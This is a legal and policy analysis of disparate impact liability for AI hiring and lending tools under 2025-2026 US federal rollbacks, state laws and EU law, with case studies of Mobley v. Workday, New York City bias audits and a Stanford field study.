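On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which set a policy of eliminating disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". It directed federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority and to review their regulations. An executive order can't repeal a statute or overrule the Supreme Court, so applicants, tenants and borrowers can still sue on their own. But the government is less likely to investigate or sue on their behalf, which matters when the evidence is inside a company's software.

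For employment, the next step was an opinion from the Justice Department on June 9, 2026, which Felhaber Larson's *U.S. Department of Justice “Declares” EEOC’s Disparate-Impact Framework Unconstitutional* says the EEOC's chair had requested. It concluded that the Uniform Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, because they pressure employers to make decisions based on race. As Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, reported, the opinion would narrow each step of the test:

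- Applicants would have to show that the practice itself caused the gap, and not outside factors.
- Employers would only need to show that the practice was rational or helpful for a valid business purpose.
- An alternative would have to serve that purpose equally well.

Under this reading, disparate impact is a way of catching probable intentional discrimination, not a separate wrong. An employer could defend its use of a language model much more easily, since saving recruiters' time is a rational purpose. But Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out that the opinion doesn't have the force of law. Employers can still lose disparate impact cases under Title VII, though they can now use the opinion's arguments.

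The four-fifths guideline is losing its official status. The federal personnel office removed references to the Uniform Guidelines from its own rules, effective July 31, 2026, according to the law firm NT Lakis. The EEOC's plan to rescind its part of the Guidelines was under White House review when Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* appeared in October. National Law Review reports that the government's schedule projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Courts could still use the four-fifths ratio as a rule of thumb, and the 1991 Act doesn't mention it.

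On August 7, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency that also enforces credit law, announced that it would stop bringing disparate impact claims of any kind. Its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* argues that such claims serve no useful purpose. The FTC reasons that investigators can already search for evidence of a hidden motive behind a neutral policy, so disparate impact adds only cases in which no such evidence exists. It argues that the gaps between groups in those cases may simply reflect differences that arose elsewhere. The statement cites the legal scholar Gail Heriot, who offered to give $10,000 to charity if anyone could name a job qualification with no disparate impact on any group, and says no one has yet claimed the money.

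This reasoning assumes that a gap comes either from someone's motive or from an innocent difference between groups. A language model's use of proxies can produce a gap without either. When a paired test holds applicants' qualifications constant and still finds a gap, differences in qualifications can't explain it, and the employer may have had no motive to discriminate.

### The dispute over credit law

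Since 1977, the regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 had included an "effects test" modelled on Griggs. On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a rule removing the test, effective July 21. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) now states that the Act does not provide for the test. Lenders remain liable for neutral criteria that work as proxies only if the criteria are "designed or applied with the intention" of helping or harming people because of a protected characteristic.

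The CFPB bases its argument on the wording of the statute. In Inclusive Communities, the Supreme Court held that discrimination laws cover disparate impact when their text refers to the consequences of actions and not just to people's mindset, and when that reading fits the law's purpose. Title VII forbids practices that "otherwise adversely affect" an employee's status, and the Fair Housing Act forbids making a home "otherwise" unavailable. The credit law, which makes it unlawful to "discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of race, sex, age and other characteristics, has no similar phrase. The CFPB notes that the old rule relied entirely on legislative history, mainly congressional reports from 1975 and 1976, and argues that this history can't make up for words missing from the statute.

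Critics respond with arguments from the law's text and history. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, argues in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that Griggs used the phrase "on the basis of" when discussing disparate impact. The Senate report on the 1976 amendments also named Griggs as a guide to applying the law. Regulators of both parties then read the law as covering disparate impact for about 50 years, and Congress amended it several times without objecting to that reading.

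Critics who commented on the draft rule pointed to a separate section of the Fair Housing Act on property loans. Like the credit law, this section forbids a business to "discriminate" and doesn't mention effects, but the Supreme Court held in Inclusive Communities that it covers disparate impact too. The CFPB replies that the section has an exemption for appraisers that would be pointless if the Act covered only intentional discrimination, and that the credit law has no equivalent.

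The critics in turn cite the credit law's section on punitive damages, which requires courts to consider how far a violation was intentional. This seems to imply that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB answers that the words may refer to degrees of intent, such as the difference between purpose and recklessness. That is possible, but the critics' reading is more natural.

The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether the credit law allows disparate impact claims, and lower court decisions don't settle the question. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts had accepted such claims and two had assumed without deciding that they were possible, but none had analysed the law's text closely. The Supreme Court later vacated one of the two favourable decisions on other grounds. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement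 Standards* notes that judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute, so a borrower can still ask a court to reject the CFPB's view.

Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington, DC, arguing that the rule conflicts with the statute, that the CFPB did not properly weigh the rule's costs or answer comments, and that the bureau's acting director had no authority to issue it. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and an association of community developers sued in Massachusetts on October 29, 2026. NCLC represents these plaintiffs, so its account of the law is also an advocate's. Neither court seems to have issued a decision on the rule by early December.

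### How unintended proxy use escapes both theories

In Cook and Kazinnik's mortgage experiment, Llama 3.1 70B charged Howard graduates more than otherwise identical graduates of Brigham Young University. To see what the rule changes, suppose that a lender used this model for car loans and told it to ignore race, and that the gap was the same.

Under the old rule, a Howard graduate could have argued that the lender's model had an unjustified effect on Black borrowers. Under the new one, she would need to show that someone designed or applied the model intending to disadvantage them. The lender didn't choose college as a criterion and had told the model not to discriminate, so she could prove that the model used a proxy and still have no claim under the regulation.

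Many commenters on the draft rule raised this problem for AI models. The CFPB replied that borrowers are still protected against proxies and pretexts for intentional discrimination, and that disparate impact liability might discourage lenders from using AI to expand access to credit. It added that any gap in the statute was Congress's choice. This is a consistent reading of the statute, but it doesn't offer a remedy to a borrower whose lender, relying on a model, unintentionally charged them more because of race.

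The rule may also discourage testing. If a lender runs a paired test, finds a gap and keeps using the model, a borrower can cite the test as evidence that the lender knew of the gap. A lender that never runs the test has no reason to know of one. Several lenders and trade groups asked the CFPB to confirm that they could still estimate borrowers' race to check their own lending. The CFPB declined, saying such guidance would be too detailed for a regulation.

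### State laws

State law fills part of the gap. Greenberg Traurig notes that courts and agencies have read New York and Illinois law to allow disparate impact claims in lending. New York's financial regulator reminded lenders of this on the day the federal rule appeared. According to NCLC, every state except Mississippi has some law on credit discrimination, though not all of these laws cover disparate impact.

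An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, effective January 1, 2026, bars employers from using AI in recruitment and other employment decisions in a way that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups. It also bars them from using zip codes as a proxy for those groups. The ban on discriminatory effects matters more than the one on zip codes because it doesn't depend on intent and could apply to Howard or a graduation year as well as to an address. Washington, who lives in Chicago, might therefore have a state claim over her 1994 degree, even though federal law as applied there gives outside applicants no disparate impact claim for age.

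California's employment rules on automated decisions, in force since October 2025, define a proxy as a characteristic or category closely correlated with a protected one. This definition is broad, but using a proxy is unlawful only if it discriminates. The rules also make an employer's anti-bias testing relevant to its defence, including how recent and thorough the tests were and what the employer did about the results. This gives California employers a reason to test that the federal credit rule does not give lenders.

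Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, by contrast bans developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a disparate impact alone is not enough to prove that intent. An employer that uses the same screener nationwide could therefore comply with the Texas AI law but break the law in Illinois. Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, including unintended effects, but legislators postponed and then revised it.

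### Direct and indirect discrimination in Europe

European law makes a similar division but draws the line elsewhere. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably on grounds of a protected attribute, and it doesn't require intent. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Employers generally can't justify direct discrimination by race or sex, though they can sometimes justify direct discrimination by age. Whether using a proxy counts as direct or indirect discrimination therefore affects whether an employer can justify it.

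Using some proxies counts as direct discrimination. In James v Eastleigh Borough Council (1990), a British council gave free swimming to people of pensionable age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Mr James, who was 61, had to pay, while his wife, also 61, got in free. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, ruled that this was direct sex discrimination, even though the council only wanted to help pensioners, because pensionable age itself differed by sex.

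In *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms*, Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth (2023) argue that lawyers have been too quick to class all algorithmic bias as indirect discrimination. If an algorithm relies on a criterion that is inextricably linked to a protected attribute, the result is direct discrimination, and the algorithm's accuracy or efficiency is no defence. The paper also discusses decisions shaped by a person's conscious or unconscious bias, which English courts already treat as direct discrimination. This rule is harder to apply to language models because the courts developed it for human decision-makers.

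Weerts and colleagues turn this argument into a legal test based on their distinction between proxy capacity and proxy use. A court would find direct discrimination only if the cue or set of cues could stand in well enough for the attribute (proxy capacity) and the algorithm used that capacity in its decision (proxy use).

The difficulty is how strong the link must be. Pensionable age matched the legal difference between men and women exactly, but few cues in a résumé do. Not everyone who attended Howard is Black. Two decisions of the EU's Court of Justice show how uncertain the boundary is:

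- In CHEZ (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had mounted meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district, but at normal height elsewhere. The Court held that this would be direct discrimination if the company did it for reasons relating to the residents' ethnicity.
- In Jyske Finans (2017), a Danish lender asked for extra identification from a customer born in Bosnia and Herzegovina. The Court held that country of birth alone did not establish ethnic origin, and found neither direct nor indirect discrimination on that ground.

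If a model marked down a postcode because of its residents' ethnicity, this would resemble the electricity company's practice in the CHEZ case. The claimant, a shopkeeper, was not Roma, but the Court allowed her claim because the practice affected her in the same way as her Roma neighbours. The decision could therefore also help applicants whose ethnicity a model infers wrongly.

European law makes it harder for employers to avoid liability for unintended proxy use. If the proxy is linked closely enough to a protected trait, the employer is liable for direct discrimination even if it didn't intend to discriminate. If the link is weaker, the applicant can usually still claim indirect discrimination and make the employer justify the screener. The applicant still has to produce enough evidence to suggest discrimination, which is hard without access to the model.

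### Whether testing and correcting by race is unequal treatment

The FTC and CFPB both object that disparate impact law causes the discrimination it is meant to prevent, because an employer that wants to avoid a lawsuit may track its results by race and adjust them until they match. Both agencies cite Justice Scalia's opinion in Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), in which he described disparate impact rules as placing "a racial thumb on the scales". In that case, New Haven had discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than Black ones. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment of those who had passed, since the city lacked strong evidence that it would otherwise lose a disparate impact case.

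The objection is strong against some corrections, such as giving Black applicants extra points or setting a lower threshold for them. The 1991 Act also forbids employers from adjusting employment test scores or using different cut-offs on the basis of race or sex, and a model's score for an applicant may well count as such a test score.

That objection is much weaker against a paired test, because the test uses invented names and affects no real applicant. A paired test also doesn't need BISG, which the FTC criticises for its high error rates among minorities.

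Choosing between prompts or models after seeing their results is more contested. The Court in Ricci said that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair chance. An employer that compares two prompts before opening any applications seems to be doing this, and it then applies the same rule to every applicant. Critics of disparate impact could still object if the employer chose a prompt only to get the racial mix it wanted.

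If a paired test shows that changing an applicant's name changes the screener's answer, race is already affecting decisions, and removing that effect makes the screener less dependent on race. If the test finds no such effect, but fewer Black applicants have a qualification that the job needs, changing the scores to equalise the results would make race matter more. A rule against considering race in decisions therefore forbids the second correction but gives no reason to avoid the first.

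Testing with real applicants also raises a privacy problem, especially in Europe, where data protection law restricts the processing of information about race, religion and health. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, makes a limited exception for developers of high-risk systems, which include many of those used for recruitment and credit scoring. Developers may process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic data, would not work. They must also restrict access to the data, keep it from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Sex and age do not have this special protection, so developers can test for sex and age bias without the exception, subject to ordinary data protection rules.

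## Evidence from deployed systems

Researchers know much less about the products employers buy than about the models researchers test directly. A product combines a model with the vendor's prompts and cut-offs, and a recruiter may overrule its output. The public evidence is mainly one large lawsuit, the audits that New York City requires, and a study of a hiring tool's recommendations from 2018 to 2022. None of it measures proxy use by a language model screening real applicants.

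### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells software that large employers use to manage hiring. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company on February 21, 2023, according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025). HR Dive reports that he had applied for over 100 jobs at companies using Workday's tools and got none. Many rejections arrived immediately or in the middle of the night, so he inferred that they were automated. Automated rejections don't show that AI made the decisions, because an employer can also set a simple rule that rejects anyone without a required licence.

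Workday was not the employer for any of these jobs, so Mobley argued that it acted as the employers' agent. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the case go ahead on that theory. According to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, she found it plausible that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional role of rejecting and advancing candidates. She dismissed the intentional discrimination claims but let the disparate impact claims continue.

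On May 16, 2025, Judge Lin of the Northern District of California allowed the age claim against Workday to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 and over could join. Workday had warned that the group might include hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice." Her order was preliminary, and Workday could challenge it after both sides had gathered more evidence.

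On June 22, 2026, Lin ruled that even applicants who lived and applied outside California could pursue claims under its law, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that she also kept a disability claim based on "proxy indicators" of illness. The plaintiff, who has asthma and survived cancer, alleges that the tools can infer poor health from medical leave or from patterns that suggest treatment and recovery. Duane Morris, a law firm, notes that Workday had disputed only the plaintiff's right to add these allegations, not whether they were sufficient, so the ruling doesn't address whether the tools make such inferences.

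In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify the case as a class action. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) describes two of their arguments about race. One is that Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse College, which could have signalled that he is Black. A tool that recognises the college would not necessarily penalise applicants who list it, since the open models in Karvonen and Marks' college experiment favoured applicants linked to Howard and Morehouse. The other argument, which Workday disputes, is that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces, which could teach it to repeat past bias.

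In a response filed on November 10, 2026, Workday opposed the class action and asked Judge Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of these people, and that employers made the decisions. Workday adds that the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation. If Lin breaks up the collective, its members would have to sue individually. She has scheduled a hearing for March 9, 2027.

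No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate. The company calls the claims false and says its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits". This standard, known as fairness through unawareness, doesn't rule out the alleged use of proxies, because a degree from Morehouse is both a qualification and a cue to race.

### Whether Workday's tools are language models

The lawsuit challenges three features. Candidate Skills Match compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting, Spotlight grades applicants from A to D, and Fetch suggests past applicants and other people for open jobs. Workday's *Concept* (2023), a page in its manual, attributes Candidate Skills Match to "machine learning", a term that covers both language models and much simpler programs. *Workday's AI Features as of February 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the company's fact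 sheets, doesn't mention a language model for any of the three. It does name a generative model from Google for a separate tool that edits messages, so the omission suggests but doesn't prove that the three features didn't use such a model at the time.

The manual also states that Candidate Skills Match ignores total years of experience and how recently an applicant acquired a skill. This removes two obvious cues to age, though skill with outdated software could still suggest an applicant's age.

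Some other hiring products do use language models. PageUp's *AI Transparency Statement* describes a feature that uses a language model to compare each résumé with the job description. Eightfold AI sells an automated interviewer that uses one language model to write the questions and another to score a transcript of the answers.

### What New York City's audits measure

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test the tools every year, to publish a summary of the results, and to notify candidates. DLA Piper (2026) explains that the law applies only if the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. HiredScore, which Workday acquired along with the Spotlight and Fetch features, believes the law covers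 neither feature.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. For a tool that gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample.

BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2026) covers Eightfold's interviewer. It counted scores at or above the median, which 75.4% of 1,250 men and 74.7% of 395 women achieved. The impact ratio for women is:

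$$\frac{0.747}{0.754}\approx 0.99$$

The tool passed, but about three-quarters of each group reached the cut-off, presumably because many candidates scored exactly the median. An employer that invites only the top 10% would use a much higher cut-off, and the gap between groups could be different there.

Eightfold had too little data on candidates' race, so it tested for racial gaps with simulated interviews. A language model played candidates with personalities such as "anxious" or "evasive", and only their names indicated race. With 238 interviews for each of seven groups, the ratios ranged from 0.963 to 1, and Black candidates scored highest. The test varied names but not dialect, which had a much larger effect in Törnberg's experiments and matters more for a product that scores what people say.

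Even an audit of real applicants can neither prove nor exclude proxy use, because groups may differ in their qualifications. Combining several jobs in one table can also hide gaps. Suppose a tool screens applicants for two jobs:

| Job | White applicants passed | Black applicants passed | Lower rate divided by higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 80 of 100 | 180 of 300 | 0.75 |
| Office | 90 of 300 | 20 of 100 | 0.67 |
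| Both | 170 of 400 | 200 of 400 | 0.85 |

Black applicants do worse in each job but better overall, because more of them applied for the job that accepts more people. The ratio for each job is below the four-fifths guideline, but the combined ratio is above it.

### How the city enforces the law

In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 "ineffective". The main problems were misrouted complaints and superficial reviews of published audits, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). The city agency found one violation among 32 employers, according to Recruitmentzilla, a recruitment website. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same employers. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

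A closer review might also find errors in the audits. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025) for Eightfold's résumé-matching model reports that 59.9% of applications from men and 62.4% of those from women scored above the median. The ratio of the men's rate to the women's is 0.96, but the table lists 0.932. Both figures are above the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths guideline.

*Null Compliance* (2024) checked 391 employers and found published audit reports from only 18. The other 373 didn't necessarily break the law, because some may not use such a tool and others may have decided that the law doesn't cover theirs.

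### A study of four million applications

The closest thing to field evidence is a Stanford study of a hiring tool's recommendations, covering 4 million applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) calls it the first large-scale study of hiring algorithms in real use. eWeek's *Stanford Study* reports that in about one in ten positions, the tool recommended Black applicants at less than four-fifths the rate of the most favoured group. The same was true for Asian applicants in about one in twenty positions.

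Positions with a gap for Black applicants received 26% of all Black applicants. Small positions can fall below the four-fifths threshold by chance, but these had more Black applicants than average, so chance is less likely to explain the whole pattern. If the tool had recommended Black and Asian applicants as often as the most favoured group, 40,000 more of their applications would have advanced. The study also found that a tool can pass an audit of all jobs combined while screening out groups for particular roles, as in the warehouse and office example.

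American Bazaar's *Stanford study reveals bias toward Black and Asian applicants in AI hiring* (2026) also reports the conclusion that the tool could distinguish applicants by race without being given that information. The gaps between racial groups don't establish this on their own, since qualifications may have differed too. The data end in 2022, before employers began using today's language models.

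Workday's more recent *Responsible AI and Bias Mitigation for HiredScore Spotlight* reports an outside firm's analysis of Spotlight's grades for applicants to Workday's own jobs in the New York City area between September 2025 and February 2026. The firm found "no evidence of disparate impact". The analysis covered only the five job profiles with the most applications and left out people who had not given their race or gender. Like the city's audits, it can't show whether Spotlight used proxies.

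### Why direct evidence is missing

No vendor or independent researcher seems to have published a measurement of proxy use in a live hiring system in 2025 or 2026. One obstacle is missing demographic data. In the 2025 audit of Eightfold's matching model, race was unknown for 60.3 million applications and known for only 16.2 million. If applicants who state their race differ from those who don't, the audit's published ratios may not describe the whole applicant pool. In the Workday case, the plaintiffs' expert could not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained did not include it.

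Vendors also keep their tests private. Workday says it rigorously tests its products for harm to protected groups, but in May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that it did not have to give the plaintiffs its bias-testing data. Attorney-client privilege protected the results because Workday's lawyers had selected the data to give legal advice. Lin upheld the ruling in June. Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed* recommends the same arrangement to other companies, which could make such evidence even scarcer.

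The magistrate judge also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because Workday had no legal right to demand it from them. Maatman, Brown and Underwood note in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that some customers had told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday.

Even with complete records, it would be hard to separate a tool's effect from a recruiter's. Workday points out that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, both from 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features made no difference, because most applications fail anyway. The plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, say that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024 and made about 27 million offers, or roughly one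 for every 13 applications. Most people in every group would still report rejection or silence even if a tool considerably lowered one group's chances.

A vendor could avoid most of these problems by running paired versions of past applications through the live product and comparing the scores before any recruiter saw them. Outside researchers usually can't do this. They can send fictitious applications to employers, but they see only the employer's final response, which may reflect the tool, the recruiter or both.
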